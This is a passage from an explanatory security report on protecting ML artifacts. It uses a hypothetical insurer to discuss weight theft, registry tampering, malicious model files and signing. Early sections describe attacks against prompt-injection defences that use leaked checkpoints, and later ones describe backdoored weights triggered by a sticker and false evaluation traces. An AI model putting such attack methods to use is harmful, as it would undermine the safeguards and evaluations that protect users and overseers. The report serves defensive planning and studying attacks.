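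They also looked for a single piece of text that would work in many prompts, which would be useful to an attacker who can't see the rest of the prompt. Against the same Llama 3 model, the text succeeded in 75.3% of 198 prompts that they hadn't used to build it, compared with 0% for text found by the standard search.

An intruder who reaches the training stack may find a whole series of checkpoints. The paper describes checkpoints as unavailable to real attackers, but that is true only of outsiders. The insurer's three abandoned checkpoints are less useful for this purpose because they come from a different training run and would serve only as stand-ins for the live assistant.

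Attackers may not need the original checkpoints. Yang and colleagues created 51 versions by mixing the weights of the undefended and defended models in different proportions, and the same method succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts (90%). With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. A thief with the insurer's adapter could probably build a similar series by downloading the public base model and applying the adapter at different strengths. Deleting old checkpoints therefore wouldn't remove the danger if the adapter had also leaked.

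The study also tried the text found on the defended Llama 3 model against a separately released Llama 3.1 model with a newer version of SecAlign. It succeeded 63.9% of the time, although the search for it used none of the Llama 3.1 model's weights. Text found on models from the Mistral and Qwen families never worked. So the model's family name, though the least useful item in the table, could determine whether a stand-in model works at all.

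The three models are small by current standards, with roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the effect might be larger or smaller in the models companies now use. The checkpoints revealed a weakness in these defences that outside researchers have since found without checkpoints. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, describes stronger attacks that adapt to each defence and get past protections against prompt injection.

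### Whether attackers need inside knowledge

Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how they work except the key. By the same reasoning, a model that is safe only while its weights are hidden is poorly defended. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that researchers have produced many improvised defences that relied on secrecy and eventually failed.

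Secrecy still has value, even though the principle is a good way to judge a defence. A company can replace a leaked cipher key in minutes, but it has to retrain a leaked model, which takes longer. The new model may also have the same weaknesses if it learns from the same data, as the high transfer rate between deepfake detectors suggests. Until a company has a defence that survives disclosure, hiding the weights can at least make attacks slower and easier to notice.

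A more practical objection is that criminals usually manage without these artifacts. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, studied phishing pages that had confused a security company's commercial detector. Out of 4,600 pages, they picked the first 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool it. The tricks were simple and didn't require a copy of the detector. They included blurring or cropping a logo and changing the style of the impersonated company's name.

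This evidence could miss more careful attacks, because the researchers looked only at pages that the detector couldn't classify with high confidence and so went to a human analyst. An attacker with a stolen copy of the detector could have prepared a page that it would classify as safe with high confidence, and that page would never have entered the sample. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't be sure how a given page was made.

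Skilled outsiders can evade a detector using only the scores it returns. Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages without changing how they looked. The seven detectors returned only a probability that a page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The team that used the fewest queries needed 320 in total. It had two people and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, partly because it waited to see how others did. A person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. With stolen copies of the detectors, the teams could have made nearly all of those attempts in private.

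Weights also help an attacker less when the model is only one of several safeguards. Facebook's anti-spam system checks for automated behaviour, suspicious accounts and unusual activity before it relies on models that judge a post's content. A spammer with a copy of the content model would still have to get past the other checks, and usually can't tell which one blocked them. A settings file describing all the checks might help that spammer more than one model's weights.

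The figures suggest that stolen weights help an attacker least against an undefended model, which outsiders can often fool without them. They help more when a model resists ordinary attacks, or when its owner relies on noticing and blocking repeated attempts. Nearly all of the measurements come from laboratories, so they show what attackers could do with inside knowledge rather than how often criminals use it.

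### Testing a model as if its weights had been taken

A company can't know which artifacts an intruder will find, so it should test its models as if the weights have already been stolen. In July 2026, MITRE added regular red-team exercises to its list of recommended protections for AI systems. MITRE asks the team to state in advance what access and knowledge the imagined attacker has. For the insurer, that should include the weights, configuration, system prompts, logs and any surviving checkpoints. Yang and colleagues found that a test with checkpoints needs about as much computing as a standard evaluation.

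The test is worth running twice, once with full access and once with only what a customer can see. If testers with customer access raise the insurer's estimate on 12 of 200 photographs (6%) and testers with the weights raise it on 170 (85%), the insurer is relying heavily on keeping the model secret. If both groups succeed on 170, better protection for the weights would do little to stop this kind of fraud.

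The testers need the weights of the model in use. Serrano and colleagues retrained their detectors on altered images, a common defence. In their best result, average attack success fell from 85.7% to 16.1% when the stand-in had the same architecture as the target. However, they had built the attack images using the detectors from before the retraining. Someone with the new weights could calculate a fresh attack, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work. The same retraining didn't help on images from another collection, where average success went from 53% to 55.7%.

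Retraining of this kind also costs money and can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that most companies should consider the security of everything around the model before retraining it. Dark Reading reports similar advice from the Azure exercise, including a simple check that the model isn't assigning too many resources. The insurer could have a person inspect any car whose estimate is unusually high for its model and age. A fraudster with the weights could still fool the model, but would then have to get the claim past the inspector.

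The tests produce a new artifact, a collection of photographs known to work against the live model. The insurer should add this collection to its inventory and restrict access to it as tightly as to the weights, because a fraudster who found the photographs could use them without calculating anything.

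## Tampering with registries and data stores, and how to check integrity

An intruder who can write to the registry can replace the live repair-cost model without taking anything out of the network. Every system that loads the model from the registry will then get the intruder's version. A fraudster who only has a stolen copy of the model still has to fool the live one with each photograph.

### How one altered entry spreads

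Suppose the insurer runs its estimate service on 20 servers. When each server starts, it fetches the model version labelled "champion" from the registry, and uses the copy inside its container image only if that fails. On Monday afternoon an intruder with an MLOps engineer's login adds an altered model as version 41 and moves the label from version 40 to the new one.

At first nothing changes, because the running servers already have version 40 in memory. The insurer shuts down 12 of them overnight to save money, and they load version 41 when they restart on Tuesday morning. The other eight still run version 40, so a customer who sends the same photograph twice may get two different estimates. A nightly job that re-estimates open claims has also loaded the altered model. That afternoon, a data scientist begins training version 42 from the current champion.

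On Wednesday somebody notices and moves the label back, but the 12 servers keep running version 41 until they restart. The nightly job's estimates are already in the claims files, and version 42 may have inherited the change. The insurer can undo tampering, unlike theft, but it has to know which systems loaded the wrong version and what they did with it.

Like MLflow, Google Cloud's model registry has movable labels. It picks the version with the default label when a user doesn't name one, according to Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases*. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes a similar weakness in KServe, an open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers. KServe usually downloads a model as the service starts, from an address whose contents may have changed, and doesn't verify what arrives. A cluster may check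 the signatures on its container images, but it finishes those checks before the model download begins.

### Files that run code when loaded

Some model files can run a program on any machine that loads them, with the same permissions as the software doing the loading. Many older formats use pickle, Python's own method of saving objects, which engineers like because it can save almost anything. To rebuild an object, the loading software follows instructions in the pickle file, which can include calls to other functions.

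A model may also come with separate Python files. If its architecture is new, a settings file may not fully describe how the weights fit together, so the user has to let the loading software run the designer's code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, published in January 2026, found about 45,000 repositories with such code on five model hubs. Hugging Face had 36,697 of them, or 1.74% of its 2.1 million models. The researchers identified most of them by tags and file names, so some may load without the extra code.

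The researchers then narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run during loading, and searched those for weaknesses and known signs of malware. The malware search flagged 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but more than four fifths of the matches were for a 3D-graphics file format. The study is good evidence that many models need users to run a stranger's code, but it doesn't show how many of those models are malicious.

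Some formats that describe a model as plain data can also carry code. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, reviewed five hubs and five frameworks (software for building models), then examined two tools advertised as loading complete models safely. These were the "safe mode" in Keras, and Skops, which saves models from the scikit-learn framework. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a text format that can name functions the loader needs to rebuild the model, and neither tool checked those names strictly enough.

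The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in Keras and three in Skops, that let a model file run an attacker's code. In one, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting for files in its older format and gave no warning. The developers have fixed all six, so a company should use at least Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that users shouldn't rely on safe mode for this kind of protection.

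The setting's name affects how people feel about it. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would be running certain code. Their average answer rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small, but the results suggest that engineers may skip other precautions after seeing the word "safe".

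Both studies looked at whether hubs scan uploads. The table shows what they found in the hubs' documentation in autumn 2025, and some hubs may have changed since.

| Hub | Automatic malware scan | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, with several scanners | Warnings, badges for verified organisations |
| Kaggle, including TensorFlow Hub | None documented | Isolated online notebooks |
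| Keras Hub | None documented | Standard file format |
| PyTorch Hub | None documented | Asks users whether they trust a repository |
| ModelScope | None documented | Warning after download |
| OpenCSG | None documented | Community guidelines |
| OpenMMLab | None documented | Maintainers review contributions |

Scanning catches some malicious files but misses others. Several weeks after their six flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a test file for each, with Hugging Face's permission. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and never finished checking a fourth. It labelled the other two "Safe", although none of its scanners supported their format. It also labelled some harmless models "Unsafe". Counts of suspicious models on the hub, such as the 51,700 that the security firm Protect AI had flagged by April 2025, therefore probably include false alarms.

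A hub's scanners don't protect the insurer's private registry from an intruder who uploads a file there directly. The insurer might notice a model server opening an unusual network connection or starting another program as it loads the file. Checking the model's estimates wouldn't expose the attack, because a file can run hidden code and still contain a model that works correctly.

The best protection is a format that holds only data, such as safetensors. Servers should refuse any other format when they load a model, because an intruder with access to the underlying storage can bypass the registry's upload check. A file of weights still needs code that defines the architecture, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that loading the model becomes unsafe again if that code comes from an unverified source. The insurer should take the code from a fixed, reviewed version in its own repository.

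### Models that give different answers

An intruder can also alter the model's weights, which even the safest file format doesn't prevent. If the change makes estimates worse, the insurer will notice the next time it scores the model on its test photographs. But the intruder might instead add a backdoor, such as one that raises an estimate by $1,000 only when a particular sticker appears on the bumper. If no test photograph has the sticker, the altered model gets the same score as the original.

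Someone with an ordinary account could have made such a change through a flaw in MLflow, CVE-2026-2651. A company can set up MLflow so that users upload and download files through its server. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026), the server didn't check permissions for individual files when users uploaded a large file in parts, so one user could overwrite another's artifacts. Croatia's national computer emergency response team (CERT) lists the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10 in its vulnerability database. The attacker needs a login, and someone else has to act, such as by loading the file.

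At the insurer, a contractor with an account for one small project could have replaced the weights behind version 40 without anyone moving a label. The registry page would have kept the same version number and link to the original training run. The inventory lists only MLOps engineers and the training pipeline as able to write to the model, so it would have been wrong. NVD's entry gives 3.10.0 as the fix but also lists a later development version as affected. Upgrading to 3.15.0, which the insurer needs anyway because of the notification flaw, avoids this uncertainty.

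Comparing the model's hash with the approved one would expose the replacement, since any change to the weights changes the hash. The insurer has to keep the approved hash where people with write access to the registry can't change it. If the hash is stored beside the model, an intruder can replace both. Large models consist of many files, so the approved record should list a hash for each one, including the settings files.

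The check takes almost no extra time if the server computes the hash while downloading. Kliukovkin found that downloading a 140 GB model took about 37 minutes with or without hashing. Reading the whole model again to hash it after the download raised the total to 57 minutes. These times come from one machine with a fairly slow disk, but the comparison should hold wherever the disk or network is slower than the processor can hash. Someone could still alter the file after the check and before the server loads it, so the copy on the server should be read-only.

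The deployment settings should also name a fixed version and its hash instead of "champion". They should likewise identify container images by digest, which is a hash of the image's contents, because a tag such as "latest" can be moved to a different image. Trend Micro's researchers found thousands of container registries that strangers could apparently write to. If a server pulls an image from one of these registries by tag, it gets whatever someone last put there. Pulling by digest returns either the original image or an error.

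Fixed references slow releases because someone has to edit the deployment settings each time. They also move the risk to those settings, since an intruder who can change them can approve any model. The insurer should therefore require a second person to review changes to the settings.

### False records in training and testing

An intruder who can't touch the model may be able to change what the next one learns. Suppose the training data contain 400,000 repair bills, including 1,000 for one type of headlight, and an intruder adds $1,000 to 500 of the headlight bills. The average of all the bills rises by only

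(500 × $1,000) ÷ 400,000 = $1.25.

Nobody would notice that, but the average for the headlight would rise by $500. The insurer is more likely to spot the change if it compares each part's average with the one in the previous version of the dataset, though it could still mistake a smaller change for inflation. The live service would not show the effect until engineers trained and released a new model, perhaps months later.

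The insurer can record a hash of each dataset version when it arrives and check the hash again before training. This reveals later changes but not errors already present on arrival, such as false labels from the labelling firm. To find those errors, somebody has to compare a random sample with the original bills and photographs.

False test records can mislead a company about a model even if nobody has altered the model itself. An experiment tracker may also store traces, which are step-by-step records of how an AI application handled each request. CrowdSec points out that teams use traces to judge whether a model behaves correctly. CVE-2026-2652, the gap in MLflow's login check, let outsiders add false traces.

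Suppose the claims assistant handled 200 requests last week and made a serious mistake in 20 of them, a rate of 10%. If an intruder adds 800 traces of faultless answers to the tracker, the recorded rate falls to 20 in 1,000, or 2%, and the insurer may decide that the assistant is ready to write to customers without supervision. The insurer could catch this by comparing the 1,000 traces with the assistant service's own count of 200 requests.

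Comparing totals does not reveal edits to existing traces. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8147* (2026), any logged-in user of MLflow before version 3.14.0 could read, change or delete traces from experiments they had no permission to open. Before an important decision, the insurer should therefore compare individual traces with the service's logs, or rerun the tests on a copy of the test set whose hash it has checked.

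### What a signature proves

A signature lets someone check a model without having recorded its hash beforehand. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program lists the model's files with a hash for each, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the list is genuine, then recompute the hashes and compare them. One signature covers the weights, settings and other files, so an intruder can't swap just one of them unnoticed.

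A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files, but not that the model is good or that nobody tampered with it before it was signed. Suppose the insurer's training pipeline signs each new version, and the insurer keeps a separate record of the hash it has approved for production.

| What an intruder does | Is the signature valid? | Does the hash match the approved one? |
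|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the weights of version 40 | No | No |
| Moves "champion" back to version 12, an old signed model | Yes | No |
| Signs an altered model with a stolen key | Yes | No |
| Changes repair bills before the pipeline trains and signs version 41 | Yes | Yes, once the insurer approves version 41 |
| Alters version 41 after training but before signing | Yes | Yes, once the insurer approves version 41 |

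Kliukovkin therefore recommends that systems check the model's name and, if possible, its version as well as the signer. They should also refuse to start a model that has no signature, because an intruder who controls the storage can delete the signature.

The problems in the last two rows are harder to fix. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing as early as possible, since a malicious insider could alter a model between training and publication. Signing the weights as soon as training ends leaves little time for the change in the last row. It doesn't fix the problem with the repair bills, but a signed record of which dataset went into the model would at least help the insurer find every version trained on them.

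More organisations sign models than check the signatures. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model published in its own catalogue since March 2025. It signs them just before publication, so the signatures can't reveal earlier tampering. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle automatically signed each upload under the uploader's identity. These signatures would expose a model falsely published in Meta's name, but probably not one uploaded through a stolen Meta account.

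Red Hat's *Technology previews* includes a tool, offered for early testing, that verifies models before they run. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that companies still had to set up such checks by hand. His design for building them into KServe was under review.

The publisher of a language model may sign the full-size weights, but that signature doesn't cover the smaller versions, compressed by somebody else, that many people run. If the person who compressed the model signs the new file, the signature proves who made it but not that it came faithfully from the original. To confirm that, someone has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

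*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a format often used for compressed models. Of the 198 that contained model files, none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, partly because GGUF has no field for details of the machine and software build, which can change how numbers round. Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories, and seven matched exactly after they worked out two settings the publishers hadn't listed. The main problem is therefore poor record-keeping, which the insurer can avoid by compressing the assistant's base model in-house, recording every setting and signing the result.

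### Who may register a model and who may promote it

The training pipeline runs whatever code is in the repository, so an intruder with a data scientist's repository token could use the pipeline to register a model, sign it and move the "champion" label.

The insurer should let the pipeline add new versions but not choose which version customers get. A person should make that choice from a different account, after checking the model's signature and test results. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* describes a similar arrangement, with production models in their own catalogue and read-only access for data scientists. The person who promotes a model can record its approved hash at the same time.

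Separate permissions wouldn't have stopped someone from exploiting CVE-2026-2651, because MLflow failed to check them. A hash stored outside the registry would still have revealed the change.

### Deletion and ransom

An intruder with write access can also delete the insurer's artifacts, or encrypt them and demand money for the key. This is usually easy to notice, but not always. If the intruder deleted every version of the repair-cost model, running servers would keep using the copy in memory, and restarted ones would use the copy in their container image. The insurer might not find out until an engineer needed an older version. Old training photographs could be missing even longer before anyone noticed.

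It is hard to say how likely this is. CrowdSec classed some of the MLflow attacks it saw as preparation for ransomware, but it doesn't report that any of them ended with an encrypted model or dataset. An extortion group can also make threats with copied data alone, and backups don't protect against that.

To recover from deletion or encryption, the insurer needs a backup that its everyday accounts can't alter, such as disconnected disks or storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period. IT administrators can write to its present backup, so an intruder with one stolen administrator login could destroy both the originals and the copies.

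The backup also leaves out the training data. The insurer could retrain the repair-cost model cheaply, but replacing the labels would cost $600,000. The 300,000 labels would take up only 600 MB, at about 2 KB each. The photographs need far more space, but the labels are useless without them, so the insurer should back up both.

Backups need to go back further than the time it takes to notice tampering. If an intruder altered the repair bills 60 days ago and the insurer keeps copies for 30 days, every copy contains the false bills. The insurer should keep some copies for much longer, and restore one occasionally to check that its hash still matches and that the model runs.

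## Limiting what an intruder can find and take

The insurer can restore files that an intruder deletes from a backup, but it cannot make a stolen letter or adapter secret again. It therefore also has to limit what an intruder can reach. MITRE's catalogue lists two mitigations for Discover AI Artifacts, access control (AML.M0005) and encryption (AML.M0012).

### What access control and encryption stop

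MITRE asks companies to put access controls on internal model registries, limit internal access to production models, and open training data only to approved users. These measures make it harder for an intruder to find out which artifacts exist, and a compromised account exposes only what its owner had permission to use. Access control fails when the software that checks permissions has a gap, as MLflow did several times in 2026.

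Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects the insurer from people who get the file without the key, such as a thief who steals a disk or copies a backup. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), recommends encryption even at the lowest of its five security levels.

Encrypting stored weights doesn't stop an intruder who controls an account or program that has permission to decrypt them. Cloud storage normally decrypts a file automatically for any account allowed to read it, so an intruder with a data scientist's login would receive readable weights. Weights are also exposed while a model is running, because the server needs them in readable form in memory.

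MITRE records an exercise that shows this, and lists its first step under Discover AI Artifacts with the two exercises mentioned earlier. Researchers at the security firm Skyld searched the Google Photos app for Android and found model files in several places. Some were unencrypted, and the researchers captured the others once the app had decrypted them for its own use. MITRE suggests that companies consider running models on their own servers instead of customers' devices, because customers control those devices.

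Ordinary storage encryption also leaves file names, sizes and dates visible. An intruder who can list a folder will still see a file name such as "claims-letters-adapter-70b-v3", so encryption is better at keeping intruders from reading a file than from finding it.

Encryption helps more if a separate system holds the key and requires its own login. RAND's second level requires this, along with a key-management service so that keys don't end up in ordinary files. The insurer could do the same for its backup account. An intruder with a stolen storage login would then get 80 GB of data they couldn't read, unless they also had a login for the key service.

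### Deleting, disconnecting and replacing keys

The insurer can do much more than these two mitigations. The measures below are listed roughly in order of how much protection they give for the effort, starting with the most. The order is a judgement, and a company with a different map might change it.

Deletion comes first because an intruder can't steal deleted files. The insurer can delete its abandoned checkpoints, old container images and forgotten downloads on laptops, and ask the labelling firm to delete photographs from finished jobs. RAND considers it critical to gather all copies of the weights in a few controlled systems, because many other protections depend on that. Large developers find this hard too, and AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

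Deleting old files prevents researchers from resuming an old training run or rechecking its results. The insurer can limit this problem by keeping the settings and scores, which take little space, and deleting only checkpoints that nobody has claimed after 90 days. It also has to check which claims records the law requires it to keep. If the storage bill doesn't fall after a clean-up, versioning has probably preserved the deleted files.

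Next, the insurer should take the MLflow server, notebook server and similar services off the internet. Staff would connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link into the company's network. The attacks on MLflow's notification flaw showed that updates alone are too slow. Even RAND's third level, which is strict for an ordinary company, allows seven days to install a critical update on production systems. Remote staff will have an extra login and the occasional dropped connection. Some will open a temporary public link to show a colleague a demonstration, so any service that replies to a scan from outside the network is a sign that the measure is failing.

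A VPN does not stop an intruder who is already on the office network. RAND therefore also uses CISA's "zero trust" model, in which systems check every request, including those from inside the network. Under this model, each of the insurer's internal services needs its own login.

The third measure is to replace stored keys with short-lived ones. A permanent key in a notebook works until somebody cancels it, but a program can instead prove its identity when it starts and receive a credential that expires after an hour. An intruder who opens a month-old notebook then finds a credential that no longer works. This would have interrupted both chains that Hawkins describes, unless the testers had found the credentials soon after someone saved them.

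Training runs can last for days, so they have to renew their credentials. A failed renewal can ruin a run overnight, and engineers may respond by creating a permanent key for one important job and leaving it in place. The insurer should count its permanent keys every month and investigate if the number rises.

Short-lived keys don't help much if the intruder controls a running machine, because the intruder can request new ones just as the program running there does. The cloud credentials that attackers stole through MLflow were temporary. So each machine still needs narrow permissions.

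### Separating permissions and projects

Permission to list files is separate from permission to read them, and few accounts need both. An auditor may need the list of models but not the weights. The estimate service needs to read one model and doesn't need to list the others. If each account has only the permission it needs, an intruder who takes over the auditor's account learns some names but can't download anything. An intruder who takes over the estimate server can copy the repair-cost model but has to guess where the others are.

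Data scientists sometimes need both. The insurer can let them browse freely but make them request permission for each download, which expires after a day. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies stricter rules to its own weights. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. One stolen account is therefore less likely to expose the weights.

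Requiring approval for downloads slows people down, especially when a model breaks on a Friday evening and no approver is available. Approvers may also stop reading the requests. If they accept every request within a few seconds, the requirement still delays work but doesn't give the insurer much protection.

Separating projects limits the damage further. If the repair-cost model, the claims assistant and the research experiments each have their own storage, logins and training pipeline, an intruder who takes over one pipeline can reach only that project's data. But teams share data, and a researcher who can't open another project's dataset may ask a colleague for a copy, which gives the insurer one more copy to protect. It is better to give the researcher temporary access to the original. Matching hashes in two projects' storage show that people are working around the separation.

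### What a limit on outgoing traffic protects

A company can restrict where its machines send data and how much they send. The estimate servers have few reasons to contact outside addresses, so the insurer can list the permitted ones and block the rest. Training machines are harder to restrict because engineers often download new packages and models. The engineers would have to wait for someone to approve each source or add the package to an internal repository. A growing list of exceptions suggests that the restriction is becoming less effective.

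The second option is to cap the volume. One byte is eight bits, so the assistant's base model comes to

140 GB × 8 = 1,120 gigabits.

Transferring 140 GB out of the network takes about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. If the insurer allows only 10 GB a day to leave, the same transfer takes 14 days.

| Artifact | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time under a cap of 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud logins and keys | A few KB | Under a second | At once |
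| Claims-assistant adapter | 168 MB | 1.3 seconds | At once |
| Repair-cost model, one version | 1.2 GB | 10 seconds | At once |
| Claims manual and past letters | 25 GB | 3 minutes | 2.5 days |
| Base model, compressed to 4 bits | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| Base model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 14 days |
| One abandoned checkpoint | 980 GB | 2 hours | 98 days |
| Claim photographs, repair bills and test set | 12 TB | 27 hours | More than 3 years |

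The cap gives the insurer two weeks to notice the theft of a model, but anyone can download that model for free. An intruder can still immediately take the adapter, the repair-cost model, and the keys, which scored highest in the insurer's ranking.

The daily allowance only partly protects the letters, because an intruder could take 40% of them in one day and an extortion group doesn't need them all. The same allowance covers about 3,300 photographs at 3 MB each. That would be enough to threaten customers' privacy, although a competitor who wanted the full set for training would need years to copy it.

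A cap therefore works best for an artifact that is large, valuable and of little use in pieces. The weights of a leading AI laboratory's best model fit that description. The insurer's only artifact that comes close is the full collection of photographs and bills.

A cap on the insurer's office connection doesn't stop an intruder with a valid storage login from downloading files directly from the cloud provider to their own computer. To prevent this, the insurer has to set its cloud storage to refuse requests from outside its own network.

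RAND suggests much tighter caps for large models. At its fourth level, all connections together should carry out no more than a small part of the weights per year, for example 5%, and hardware should enforce the limit. For a model of 1 TB, this is

1,000 GB × 0.05 ÷ 365 = 0.137 GB, or 137 MB a day.

That is enough for about 68,000 letters of 2 KB each. The same rule would limit the insurer's adapter to 23 KB a day, or about 11 letters, which would make the claims assistant useless. This kind of cap is practical only if the model is far larger than the answers it has to send.

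Even for a large model, a laboratory should limit the total amount of data that researchers can take out, as well as each person's share. At its third security level, RAND suggests that approved researchers who run their own code on the weights could each take out 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could remove 50 GB a month and have all of a 1 TB model in 20 months. RAND also advises assuming that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory, partly because models still work fairly well at 4 bits per weight. On that assumption, the intruder would need two months. RAND's example of a limit on the total is 1% of the weights per year, far below what 50 full quotas would allow.

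Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought caps were extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic later tried a cap, announcing "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around its weights in May 2025. It reported that building them had forced it to understand how data left its systems. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet low enough.

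Caps also can't protect knowledge of how to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of this knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The files Linwei Ding copied from Google contained this sort of knowledge.

### Keeping weights inside protected hardware

The main weakness of encryption is that a model has to be readable while it runs. Confidential computing, the last measure on the list, deals with this by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside a sealed area of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read. An intruder who takes over the server's operating system should therefore be unable to copy the weights from memory the way Skyld's researchers did with the phone app.

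RAND sets three conditions for this to protect weights. The hardware must resist physical tampering. The key must originate inside the sealed area and never leave it. The area must run only code that specialists have audited and signed, and that code may send out only the model's answers. Without the last condition, an intruder could run a program that prints the weights.

This measure makes researchers' work much harder. They often need to read weights directly to debug a model or study how it works, and RAND notes that much of the popular software for both needs full access. Every change to the approved code also needs an audit. If engineers keep an unprotected copy of the weights for debugging, the measure fails, however good the hardware is.

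Experts overwhelmingly told RAND that confidential computing was an important next step. But in mid-2024, RAND considered the versions for AI processors not yet ready for production and noted that they lacked protection against physical attacks. That assessment is more than two years old, so a buyer should test current products against the three conditions.

Even perfect hardware wouldn't stop someone from using a model's answers to imitate it, because they don't need its weights to do so. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that China-based companies were doing this to leading American models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). MITRE describes a campaign in which three Chinese laboratories sent Claude more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

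### RAND's five security levels

Several of the measures above come from RAND's scale for protecting weights, which developers and governments can use to discuss how secure a laboratory is. Each level of the scale includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access logs, a second login step such as a text message |
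| 2 | Opportunistic outsiders | Weights only on servers, physical security keys, outside testing |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central copies, software that makes copying hard, approval by two people |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Separate machines for weights, caps built into hardware, confidential computing |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated networks or special sealed devices, eight independent layers of defence |

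RAND based the levels on written sources and interviews with 32 experts, so they reflect informed opinion about what should work. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. A few thought the third level's measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said in 2024 that the fifth level was not yet possible.

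Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, and others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's third level allows 100 people to run code with capped output, 50 to work with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

### How far developers say they have come

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. This level is part of Anthropic's own scale, which covers misuse as well as theft and is separate from RAND's similarly named levels. The company described more than 100 new security controls, including the traffic limits and two-person approval, and reported that 5.2% of its staff worked in security or related roles. The minimum at RAND's third level is 5%, or two dozen people if that is more.

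Anthropic said its ASL-3 protections covered criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic insiders", but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who target the company specifically. It was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and thought it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the earlier policy on 24 February 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it keeps the ASL-3 protections and includes RAND's fourth security level in its recommendations for the whole industry. Recommending that level is weaker than stating that Anthropic has reached it. Outsiders can't easily check the company's progress because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details of current protections to avoid helping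 attackers.

The most recent outside evidence is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's third level. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below the third level. A company just below that level may not reliably stop criminal groups or its own employees.

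The ratings are based on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with what Anthropic had said about itself. Both suggest that leading developers have prepared mainly for attacks by criminals and remain vulnerable to a determined government.

### What official guidance asks for

RAND ties its levels to existing American standards. The second follows NIST's framework for secure software development. The third uses NIST SP 800-171, which sets rules for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. The fourth adds FedRAMP High, a demanding government standard for cloud services, and the fifth requires protection equivalent to that for top-secret material. The government wrote these standards for sensitive information in general, so a company that follows them still has to decide how to handle checkpoints and adapters.

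MITRE's mitigation on access control is specific to AI, but its entry, last revised in July 2026, is two sentences long and contains no guidance on how many people should have access.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of leading American laboratories is a national responsibility and shouldn't be left to private business decisions. The FT's ratings support part of their case, since a company can hardly match a foreign intelligence service alone. Anthropic (2026) suggested in a June policy proposal that the theft of a covered model's weights should count as a "critical safety incident".

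### Why a small company should choose differently

A laboratory's most valuable artifact is a very large file that only a few people need to handle directly and that foreign governments may want. It therefore makes sense for the laboratory to spend heavily on data-transfer caps, isolated machines and special hardware, even if these measures slow its researchers down.

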